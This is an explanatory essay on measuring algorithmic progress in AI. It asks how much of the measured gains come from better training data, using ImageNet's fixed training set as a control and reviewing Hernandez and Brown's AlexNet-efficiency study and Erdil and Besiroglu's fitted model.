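# What ImageNet's fixed training set can tell us about the role of data in algorithmic progress

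## Why does it matter whether the training data was held constant?

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, C is approximately 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. If one laboratory reached a certain test score in 2018 and another reached the same score in 2020 with half the operations, algorithms became twice as efficient in two years by this measure.

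In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measure progress by how much computation it takes to reach a fixed score. They borrowed this approach from classical computer science, where researchers judge a sorting method by how much computation it needs to sort a list of a given length. Test scores alone are a poor measure of progress because a rise in accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than a rise from 89% to 94%, and a new record may come from more computation as easily as from a better method. Holding the score fixed and measuring the computation avoids both problems.

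Some studies report the speed of the fall as a halving time, the number of months T in which the required compute drops by half. Others report it as an annual factor, 2^(12/T), which is how many times less compute suffices after one year. For image classification, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months. The annual factor is therefore 2^(12/16), or 1.68, so a result that needed 168 units of compute one year needs about 100 the next. The log rate is the natural logarithm of the annual factor, here 0.52.

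Log rates are useful because factors from separate causes multiply, while their logarithms add. Suppose that better data alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 1.5 each year, and better algorithms alone by a factor of 2. Together they give a factor of 3, and the log rates are 0.41 and 0.69, which sum to 1.10. The data share, meaning the part of the measured log rate that is due to changes in the training data, would then be 0.41 out of 1.10, or 37%. (This assumes that the two causes do not interact, so that better data helps an old algorithm as much as a new one.)

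### What is left after compute

Analysts cannot observe the quality of an algorithm directly, so they infer algorithmic progress from models' release dates, training compute and scores. They estimate how much of the improvement in scores the extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. The remainder is similar to the Solow residual in economics, which is the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour does not account for. Economists often call this residual technology, although it includes the effects of everything they did not measure.

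The remainder includes the effect of better training data. If a developer replaces carelessly scraped web pages with well-edited text and reaches the old score with a third of the compute, the calculation yields a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even if the training code is unchanged. The people who make these estimates know this. *AI software progress*, a topic page by the research group Epoch AI, includes data quality among the sources of the gains "often called algorithmic progress". Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), who has published several of the estimates, now thinks "algorithmic progress" is a bit of a misnomer and prefers "software progress".

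Growth in the amount of training data should be separated from other changes to the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training datasets grow 2.5 times a year. This growth mostly doesn't distort measurements of algorithmic progress, because under C ≈ 6ND, doubling the tokens doubles the compute for a model of a given size, and the analyst has already counted that compute.

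Data quality is how much a given amount of data teaches a model about the task it is tested on. Villalobos and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, expect a model trained mainly on books or Wikipedia to outperform one trained purely on YouTube comments, token for token. They also note that no standard measure of quality exists. There probably couldn't be a universal one, since the ranking might well be reversed for a model meant to predict YouTube comments.

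Algorithms can also improve in data-use efficiency, which is how much they learn from the same data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests this with only 200 million tokens of text, a tiny amount, and no limit on compute. Averaging the outputs of several independently trained models gave better results than enlarging a single model, and training a fresh model to imitate an earlier one of the same design also helped. Because the text stayed the same throughout, these are algorithmic gains under any definition. Hernandez and Brown also use "data efficiency" in this sense, to mean that a newer image model needs fewer passes over the same pictures.

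The benefit of having more text is easily mistaken for the benefit of having better text. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, probably went through its training text many times, and later developers have matched it with far fewer tokens from newer collections. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) thinks a good part of this reduction came from avoiding repetition, because GPT-2 would have been much cheaper to train if OpenAI had gathered a larger collection of the same sort of text and gone through it once.

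### The case that most of it is data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), is the strongest statement of the opposite view. It argues that forecasters should add data to their usual split of AI progress into compute and algorithms, because a large fraction of what they call algorithmic progress comes from data. The argument starts from the experience that few changes to algorithms in recent years had a massive effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which itself depends on having the right problems. Other changes, such as new optimisers and new ways of normalising a model's internal signals, were minor compared with the move from barely filtered web pages to text that developers select or generate with particular skills in mind. Millidge likens the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in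 human IQ scores from one generation to the next, on the view that people score better because their whole upbringing has come to resemble the test.

The central example compares two families of language models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). According to Millidge, they have practically the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 performs vastly better, almost entirely because of its data.

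The example holds up well on architecture. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describe the same main components: a transformer (the standard neural network design for language) with the same activation function, type of normalisation and way of encoding word positions. Qwen3 adds an extra normalisation step inside the attention mechanism and has a larger vocabulary. The two reports also allow a comparison at equal compute, because the formula 6ND gives almost the same figure for the largest Llama 2 model and one of the smallest Qwen3 models.

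| | Llama 2 70B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 68.9 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 56.8 | 87.8 |

Both columns describe models before any fine-tuning. The smaller model scores higher on both tests, even though it was trained on about 9,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 29 for Llama 2, a ratio that is inefficient under the usual scaling laws. Its lead is modest on general exam questions and very large in mathematics, though the two teams prompted their models differently on GSM8K, the mathematics test. This fits Millidge's account, since the Qwen Team used specialised models to write mathematical text and generated trillions of tokens in forms such as textbooks and question-and-answer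 pairs.

But the example doesn't show that the difference is almost entirely due to better data, because Qwen3 also had eighteen times as many tokens as Llama 2. The models differed more in training setup than in architecture, since the Qwen Team trained in three stages and used scaling experiments to choose learning rates and batch sizes. The 6ND estimate also understates the compute behind Qwen3, because it leaves out what went into the older models that wrote the synthetic text. And Llama 2's text was less raw than Millidge suggests. Touvron and colleagues report cleaning it carefully and giving extra weight to the most factual sources.

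Developers' own accounts give the argument some support. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers attribute the gains over Llama 2 primarily to better and more diverse data and to larger training scale, and say that the architecture hardly changed. Anson Ho finds the general argument persuasive for a different reason. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, would then differ a million-fold in efficiency, and their algorithms do not look different enough to account for that. Still, Ho is not sure that data explains the difference, because some studies tried to exclude models that learn from other models' output and still found very fast progress. Ho's other possible explanation is scale-dependent gains, which are efficiency gains that vary with the amount of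 training compute. If a new architecture saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs, then merely building larger models will show up as algorithmic progress.

The estimated share of progress due to better data may also depend on how performance is measured. Millidge's evidence comes from benchmarks that resemble exams, where training text written to resemble exams should help most. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, agrees that better data has raised performance on benchmarks and in applications, but thinks it probably hasn't improved perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text.

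Millidge admits the evidence is thin, calling it "theoretically just vibes", and proposes an experiment to settle the matter. It would compare a leading training recipe from 2022 with one from 2025, where a recipe is everything about a training run except its data and compute, including the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Each recipe would be used to train one model on a text collection from 2022 and another on a collection from 2025, all with the same compute. Some pairs of the four models would differ only in text and others only in recipe, so comparing them would show where the gains come from. Millidge would bet heavily on the text. Patel and Han later ran a small-scale experiment of this kind for *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

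### What forecasters stand to learn

Whether forecasters can reasonably extend a measured rate of progress into the future depends on what produced it. Gains from curation draw on a stock of text that hardly grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites growth of 1.03 times a year for web text and 4 times a year for pre-training compute, and a developer can filter the same web pages only so many times. Gains from purchased data depend instead on how much developers spend. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply laboratories with expert-written examples, at around a billion dollars each. Millidge also expects that the cheap gains from data may slow while algorithms contribute more.

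New ideas run into other limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort. They also discuss the possibility that AI systems will do much of that research themselves. The cause of past gains matters here too, but its effect on the pace of progress isn't obvious. An automated researcher could compare many text collections by training small models on them and seeing which does best. So even if data accounts for a large share of past gains, future progress could be either faster or slower.

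Separating better algorithms from better data matters for judging whether a shortage of good data could hold AI back. Cunningham and colleagues list this as a possible obstacle, citing Millidge, but they also cite a contrary finding by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* finds that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that it lets models reach the same performance with less data. If so, data should not become a bottleneck. However, Ho and colleagues say their method cannot separate better text from better use of text. Their finding is reassuring if models came to need less text because algorithms learned more from each page. But if the pages were better, progress has depended on improvements in data, and we should worry about a shortage of good data.

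### A benchmark with fixed pictures

A control is a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent. For example, a farmer who wants to know whether fertiliser explains a larger harvest leaves one field without it. To test whether changes in training data explain algorithmic progress, we would like an area of AI where algorithms improved for years while the training data stayed the same, and image classification comes close.

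ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs labelled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition based on it, which began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions. The competition's classification task, now known as ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, plus 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for the official test. Many researchers report results on the validation images instead of the test images, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) does for most of its experiments. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right class is among its top five guesses.

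The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, and 2.25% in 2017. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, the neural network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. These falling errors do not by themselves measure algorithmic progress, because entrants could use more compute every year. But one can fix an error rate, such as AlexNet's, and measure how much compute later models need to reach it.

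ImageNet is attractive here because it is a fixed-training-set benchmark, meaning that all the models under comparison learn from the same examples. Most language benchmarks fix only the test questions and let developers train on whatever they like. When OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, invited other researchers to submit more efficient models, it permitted no training data other than ImageNet. This excluded other images and human-written captions, but researchers could still use automatic alterations of the pictures. If a model from 2019 matches AlexNet with less compute under such a rule, the improvement cannot come from better photographs, though it may come from better use of the same ones, which rightly counts as algorithmic progress. Some published ImageNet results do come from extra-data models, which also learned from images outside the standard training set, and an analyst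 has to keep those separate.

Comparing language models with ImageNet, where the training set was fixed, could help show how much of the language-model gains came from data. If compute requirements fell about as fast for ImageNet as for language models, it would be harder to maintain that data accounts for most of those gains. A much slower fall for ImageNet would be consistent with a large contribution from data. Byrnes mentions that an ImageNet analysis might give a different result from language models, but does not check. The measurements are at least of the same kind, since Ho and colleagues took their statistical approach from an earlier study of computer vision. But image classifiers and language models also differ in architecture, in scale and in how many people were trying to improve them, and any of these differences could move the two rates apart or closer together, regardless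 of the data.

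## How much less compute does it now take to match AlexNet?

Training a neural network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown derived their halving time of 16 months from this result. Hardware improved more slowly, since Moore's law in its original form, a doubling every two years, gives a factor of only 11 over the same seven years. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since.

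### How the measurement worked

Hernandez and Brown measured training compute by retraining fifteen published image classifiers from scratch, including AlexNet, rather than relying on the figures in the original papers. They mostly used the example code for PyTorch, a popular programming library for neural networks. For a sixteenth model, EfficientNet, they got the figures from its creators. Every model learned from ImageNet's standard 1.28 million photographs.

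The target was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, the score of their own copy of AlexNet. (The original paper gives 83.0%, but not every paper scored its models the way Hernandez and Brown did, on a single central crop of each picture.) They then multiplied three numbers for each model:

training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the count stops once the model does at least as well as AlexNet.

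AlexNet uses 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs on 1.28 million images, which gives 0.77 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 90, or 8.9 × 10¹⁶ operations. The published total is three times as large, 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, presumably because it includes the backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. EfficientNet-b0, the smallest of a family of networks from 2019, uses 0.39 billion operations per image and matched AlexNet after only 4 epochs. Its total is 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about 1/44 of AlexNet's.

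Only six of the sixteen models set a record for the least compute needed to match AlexNet when they came out, so these six define the trend. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, an online table of such records ("SOTA" stands for state of the art).

| Model | Date | Epochs needed | Operations per image (billions) | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
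|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

Some well-known networks are missing from this table. ResNet-50, the 2015 design that later became the standard benchmark for ImageNet training, needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet, when GoogLeNet already needed 4.3 times less. VGG-11 needed 38% more than AlexNet. Researchers built these networks to reach higher accuracy, and measuring compute at AlexNet's accuracy captures little of that improvement. MobileNet, by contrast, was designed for mobile phones, which have limited computing power.

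### The same pictures, but far fewer looks at them

The total gain is the product of the two gains beside it. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, and needed less compute overall only because it trained for 8 epochs instead of 90. The ShuffleNets gained more from using fewer operations per image than from training for fewer epochs. EfficientNet-b0 gained a factor of 22 from fewer epochs and a factor of 2 from fewer operations per image. On a logarithmic scale, where the two gains add up, fewer epochs account for 82% of EfficientNet-b0's total gain and a little under half of each ShuffleNet's.

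Counting repeats, AlexNet processed 115 million pictures before it reached the target, and EfficientNet-b0 processed about 5 million. Both learned from the same set of pictures, though an analyst who knew only the two totals might well conclude that EfficientNet's were better. Half or more of an efficiency gain can therefore take the form of needing less data, even though nobody has improved the data.

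This affects how we read the finding by Ho and colleagues that progress in language models was mostly "data-augmenting". A large part of the progress on ImageNet looked data-augmenting too, and it came from better learning methods. The parallel isn't exact, because EfficientNet needed fewer passes over the photographs but still trained on all 1.28 million. We can't tell from this measurement whether it would have matched AlexNet with a twentieth of them.

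### How firm is the factor of 44?

This comparison puts AlexNet at a disadvantage because the target is its own final score, 79.1%. Most networks improve quickly at first and then very slowly. AlexNet reached 78.8% by epoch 62 and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28 epochs. The newer models passed 79.1% early in training, while they were still improving fast. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the overall reduction in compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's training had stopped at epoch 62.

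This correction hardly changes the speed of progress, because even a sizeable error in the total has little effect on the rate over a long period. Using only the two endpoints, a factor of 44 over seven years means the compute needed halved every 15.4 months, and a factor of 30 means it halved every 17 months.

The learning-rate schedule is a more awkward problem. The learning rate sets how far training moves the network's parameters at each step, and researchers usually kept it constant for 30 epochs and then cut it to a tenth. Many of the newer models therefore reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31, right after the first cut. To avoid this, Hernandez and Brown let the rate fall smoothly for every model except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, without meaningfully changing the models' final accuracy.

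The choice of schedule has a fairly small effect on the overall rate of progress, but it can greatly change the gain credited to a single model. If GoogLeNet was one of the models that needed 31 epochs under the old schedule, its reduction in compute relative to AlexNet would have been about 1.1 times instead of 4.3, and nearly all of its apparent architectural advance would have come from the schedule. ShuffleNet v2 would have been affected less, because it needed 20 epochs even with the smooth schedule. With 31 epochs, its reduction would have been 16 times instead of 25, which means the compute needed to match AlexNet would have halved every 18 months up to mid-2018.

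A smoother schedule improves the training recipe, so it belongs in a measure of algorithmic progress. The comparison is open to objection because AlexNet was trained without it. The schedule would probably have helped AlexNet less, since AlexNet had to run almost to the end of its training curve anyway, but Hernandez and Brown do not report trying it.

EfficientNet's figure also depended on an adjustment. Its creators normally raised the learning rate gradually over the first 5 epochs, but they shortened this warm-up to 1 epoch for the comparison. The network matched AlexNet at epoch 4, when the usual warm-up would still have been under way. There was little other tuning. Hernandez and Brown tried other starting learning rates and amounts of decay only on ResNet-18, and the settings suggested in PyTorch's examples worked best.

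As a check on the choice of target, they also measured progress at ResNet-50's level, 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger relative of b0, reached it in 71 epochs. They report a gain of 10 times in four years and a halving time of 17 months, close to the AlexNet result. But a gain of 10 times in four years would mean a halving every 14 months, and the training compute listed for the two models in OpenAI's table differs by a factor of 23. The figure for EfficientNet-b1 seems to lack the threefold allowance for the backward pass. With that restored, the gain is nearly 8 times and the halving time about 16 months, which is still close to the AlexNet result. However, this comparison rests on one pair of models, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* objects that the method is sensitive to the threshold, with easy targets making progress look smaller.

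Hernandez and Brown also looked at the compute needed to run a finished model, which doesn't depend on how many epochs it was trained for. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet could classify images as accurately with 18 times less compute, a halving time of about 15 months.

### Which inventions made the difference?

Hernandez and Brown credit the gain to five developments, none of which involves new photographs:

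- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors reported needing 14 times fewer operations to reach the accuracy of Inception, another image classifier. Hernandez and Brown tried a few times to train a ShuffleNet without it, and the network failed to learn.
- Residual connections let signals skip over layers. ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both have them.
- Sparsity means leaving out many of the possible connections between one layer and the next. GoogLeNet's designers named it as their main inspiration, and ShuffleNet's largely credited it too.
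- Appropriate scaling means choosing a network of the right size for the target. ResNet-50 is too big for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and a smaller version was 2.1 times more efficient there.
- Architecture search lets a program look for good designs automatically. EfficientNet came out of such a search, and it was 1.8 times as efficient as the best ShuffleNet.

These attributions are mostly informed guesses. A proper test would remove one feature at a time from a successful model, and Hernandez and Brown did little of that. They rely partly on what each network's designers said about their own work, and note that designers have a reason to emphasize what was new.

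The credit for sparsity looks especially uncertain. Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain, which leaves a factor of 5.8 from ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain for normalisation and residual connections. But GoogLeNet used more operations per image than AlexNet, so its whole gain came from needing fewer epochs. If sparsity helped, it must have done so by making a larger, faster-learning network practical to train. The smoother learning-rate schedule could also explain much of the gain.

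The gain from scaling is different in kind from the others, because shrinking ResNet-50 took only a lower accuracy target and no new training method. In a study of language models, such a saving would also count as algorithmic progress, even though it doesn't come from new data.

### Why the true gain may be larger

Hernandez and Brown believe that the 44-fold estimate is too low. AlexNet was the only network in the comparison that anyone had heavily optimised for AlexNet's level of accuracy. The designers of the later networks cared about the final score, and tuning those networks to reach 79.1% quickly could only have increased the gain. As far as Hernandez and Brown could tell, the copy of AlexNet also started from better initial parameter values than the original, which probably made the 2012 model appear to need less compute than it did. They also mention low-precision arithmetic and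 better use of graphics chips, which save time and money but don't reduce the number of operations, so they would not change a figure in FLOP.

The strongest argument is that the factor of 44 leaves out the advance made by AlexNet itself, because the measurement starts there. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and the methods of 2011 might have needed a vast amount of compute to do so. Hernandez and Brown draw a comparison with the board game Go. They suggest that a scaled-up version of DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, might have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play as well, and that new capabilities in general might represent a gain of 100 times or more. These figures are guesses. It seems right to me that this kind of measurement can miss a large gain when a capability first appears, but nobody has measured how large.

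On the other hand, the factor of 44 overstates the savings because it counts only EfficientNet's final training run, not the compute used to try out many candidate networks during the architecture search. Leaving EfficientNet out avoids this problem and barely changes the trend, since ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold reduction over six years also means a halving every 15 to 16 months.

### Could AlexNet ever match the newer models?

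*Algorithmic improvement is probably faster than scaling now*, a 2023 blog post, recounts the OpenAI result. One of its readers proposed asking how much compute an old model would need to match a new one, instead of the reverse.

The two tests can give different results. If C(A, p) is the least compute algorithm A needs to reach accuracy p, Hernandez and Brown measured the gain as C(old, p) / C(new, p), with p set to the old model's accuracy. This ratio is finite as long as the new model reaches that accuracy. The reverse test sets p to the new model's accuracy instead. If the old algorithm never reaches p, however long it trains, C(old, p) is infinite and so is the gain.

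AlexNet in its original size would almost certainly fail the reverse test. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) compares networks that use about the same number of operations per image. AlexNet's first guess is right for 56.5% of images, and EfficientNet-B1's is right for 79.1%, without extra training images. (These are top-1 accuracies. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy also happens to be 79.1%.) More epochs would not close a gap of more than 22 points, given how little AlexNet gained from its last 28 epochs.

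One could also enlarge the old design. VGG-11, a deeper network without batch normalisation or residual connections, gives a rough idea of what that achieves. Its full 90 epochs take about ten times as much compute as AlexNet's, and in Hernandez and Brown's run it reached 86.8% top-5 accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 92.8% with half of VGG-11's compute. A still larger network of the old kind might match that accuracy, but at some size it would start to memorise the 1.28 million photographs instead of learning what those in each class have in common.

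The usual remedy for memorising is more data, which a fixed training set rules out. When Hernandez and Brown discuss scaling up the models of 2012, they explicitly include whatever extra data is needed to prevent memorising. An infinite answer to the reverse test could therefore reflect the size of ImageNet as much as the weakness of AlexNet. In such cases, Hernandez and Brown advise plotting performance against compute, because a single very large ratio may not mean much.

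### What has happened since 2019

OpenAI planned in 2020 to keep tracking efficiency records, but its table contains no entry later than EfficientNet.

If the 16-month trend had continued to the end of 2026, matching AlexNet would now take about 2,000 times less compute than in 2012. But it could hardly have continued in the same way, because EfficientNet already needed only four passes over the pictures. Cutting that to one pass would save at most another factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 13 would have to come from using less compute per picture, or from a model that could skip most of the pictures.

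Timed contests measure training time and cost rather than compute. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, which began in 2017, ranked teams by how quickly and cheaply they could train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. DAWNBench reported that the organisers' first attempt took more than ten days, and within months the best time was down to 30 minutes. By March 2020, when the contest closed, a team from Alibaba had done it in 2 minutes and 38 seconds. The lowest cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 by September 2018, and then to $7.43.

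The cost thus fell 184-fold in about a year. At almost the same accuracy, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in operations over four years. Most of the difference must come from faster chips, better use of them and cheaper cloud computing. The fastest entries all trained some version of ResNet-50, so new architectures contributed little. Better training methods also helped. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018), an account by the teaching and research group fast.ai, credits algorithmic creativity for a single machine beating Intel's entry, which ran on a cluster of 128 machines.

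A faster run can use more operations than a slower one. According to NVIDIA, training ResNet-50 took eight hours on one of its machines in spring 2017 and later took 80 seconds on a supercomputer with the same type of chip. The later run was 360 times faster, but much of the speedup came from using many more chips.

DAWNBench's successor, MLPerf, is even less suited to measuring algorithmic progress. Under the rules in MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, every team in the main division must use the same model, and the organisers adjust the times of runs that happened to need fewer epochs than the reference version with the same settings. This makes hardware comparisons fair, but it removes the kinds of gain that Hernandez and Brown were looking for. MLPerf has also dropped ImageNet classification, which last appeared in version 4.1. Most of the seven tests in version 6.0, for which NVIDIA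 (2026) lists its times, use language models.

"Speedruns", informal contests to train a model as fast as possible, are still popular. Recent work on ImageNet concerns models that generate pictures, as in *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (Bhanded, 2025). The nearest equivalent to the AlexNet measurement uses CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny labelled images. *CIFAR-10 Airbench* (Jordan) reports operations as well as seconds. Its fast method reaches 96% accuracy with 3.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 32.3 × 10¹⁵ for the standard way of training a ResNet-18, again on a fixed set of pictures. This tenfold saving is relative to common practice, not the best method of an earlier year, so we can't calculate a halving time from it.

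Further savings on CIFAR-10 now seem hard to find. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents searched for a faster version of the 96% method and reduced its time from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. They cut training from 45 epochs to 42 and shortened the warm-up. They also skipped most of the accuracy checks during training, which saves time without making the network learn faster.

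## What do fits to many ImageNet models show, with and without extra data?

The halving time of 16 months comes from sixteen networks and mostly one target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead collected many published ImageNet models, noted each one's date, score, training compute and number of training images, and fitted a formula relating these quantities. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every nine months. Ho and colleagues later adapted their method to language models. But the ImageNet sample includes models trained on extra data, so the nine-month estimate does not come from a fixed training set alone.

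### A formula with two parts

Erdil and Besiroglu's sample has 124 models and builds on a collection that Neil Thompson and colleagues assembled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). Thompson's team chose ImageNet because its long history provides many data points. Erdil and Besiroglu took at most three models from each paper. They left out re-implementations of older models because they found the reported scores unreliable. They also left out networks produced by architecture search, which they expected to respond differently to scale.

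Few papers state their training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. Where they could, they multiplied the number of operations in a forward pass by three, then by the number of images and epochs. Otherwise they multiplied the training time by the peak speed of the chips, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that speed.

Apart from random error, their formula for top-1 accuracy P is

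P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale, and the fit gives

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute is measured in multiples of AlexNet's, and images in multiples of 1.28 million. For AlexNet, the year terms and both logarithms are zero, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. The random error is small enough that a model predicted to score 80% typically scores within about 2 percentage points of that.

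Because the two parts multiply, neither can make up for the other. With unlimited compute, σ(C) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches σ(D), a ceiling that depends on the training set. In 2012 the ceiling for a model trained on ImageNet alone was 85.6%. Better algorithms can raise C, which has the same effect as more compute, or D, which has the same effect as more images.

### Eight months or nine?

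The halving time follows from the two slopes in C. Halving the compute lowers C by 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107, and a year of algorithmic progress raises it by 0.159. Algorithmic progress therefore offsets a halving of compute in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu report 8.95 months instead. They refitted the formula to many random resamples of their data, a procedure called bootstrapping, and averaged the halving times. A few resamples with very slow progress pull such an average up. An 8.95-month halving time means an annual factor of 2.5 and a log rate of 0.93, against 1.68 and 0.52 for Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. (The paper also puts the yearly expansion of effective compute at about 101%, which sounds like a doubling every 12 months. That number is the ratio of the two slopes, so it is a log rate of 1.01, and the annual factor is 2.7.)

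The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months, or from a tenfold to a 1.4-fold saving each year. It is wide partly because later models also tend to use more compute, which makes the effects of year and compute hard to separate. The slope for the year could be anywhere between 0.028 and 0.212. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that quite different sets of parameters fit the data almost equally well, and that between 2% and 5% of resamples produced one of these alternatives.

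Epoch AI, where both of them worked, describes the result as consistent with 16 months because 16 lies inside the interval. But the interval is wide enough to include nearly any plausible rate. Forecasters have since used a narrower range. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for estimating when transformative AI might arrive, takes the rate from this study as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is again a factor of 2.5. Its 80% interval begins at 0.244 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving time of 14.8 months, so the 16-month figure falls just outside it.

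### Models that learned from other photographs

The paper's main examples include three extra-data models (BiT-L, ViT-H/14 and ViT-e), and such models are not among the exclusions it lists. Google trained these three on private collections of hundreds of millions of images or more before adapting them to ImageNet. The formula depends on extra-data models, because if every model had learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, ln(images) would be zero for all of them and nobody could estimate how much additional images help.

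This makes the sample a weaker control than ImageNet's reputation suggests. The formula accounts for the number of images a model was trained on, but not for how useful those images were. If Google's private photographs were more useful than their number alone would indicate, the fit could easily attribute the extra performance to the year, where it would count as algorithmic progress, or to compute, because the models trained on them were also recent and very large. If the photographs were less useful, the error would go the other way.

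Ege Erdil has acknowledged that the data side of the model is weak. More than half of the ImageNet models in the sample share the same training set, which according to Erdil leaves the estimated effect of data highly uncertain. Developers who use extra data train on another collection first and then on ImageNet, and the benefit depends on how similar the two collections are. Erdil and Besiroglu tried to represent this with an extra parameter, but it didn't improve their model. They also had to add prior assumptions that pull the parameters towards zero, because without them about 5% of resamples gave unrealistic values for the data terms.

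### Dividing up the credit

Because the formula is not a simple sum, the credit for each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. For a hypothetical 2016 model with ten times AlexNet's compute and the same photographs, the formula gives 75.1%, which is 14.4 points more than AlexNet. If we change the year first, better algorithms add 10.4 points and the extra compute then adds 4.0. If we change the compute first, it adds 5.8 points and the algorithms then add 8.6. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. This gives algorithms 9.5 points (66% of the credit) and compute 4.9 points (34%).

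With data as a third cause, there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the following shares for pairs of real models. ResNeXt-101 is a 2016 successor to ResNet-50.

| Older model | Newer model | Extra images | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | no | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | no | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | yes | 41% | 47% | 12% |
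| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | yes | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-H/14 | yes | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | yes | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Going from AlexNet to ViT-e, the largest of the extra-data models, gives algorithms about 42% and data about 15%. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points hardly changes the results. (The paper's column of error reductions has a slip: it lists 23.7 points between AlexNet and ResNet-50, while the other rows imply about 14. The shares come from the formula's predictions and don't depend on that column.)

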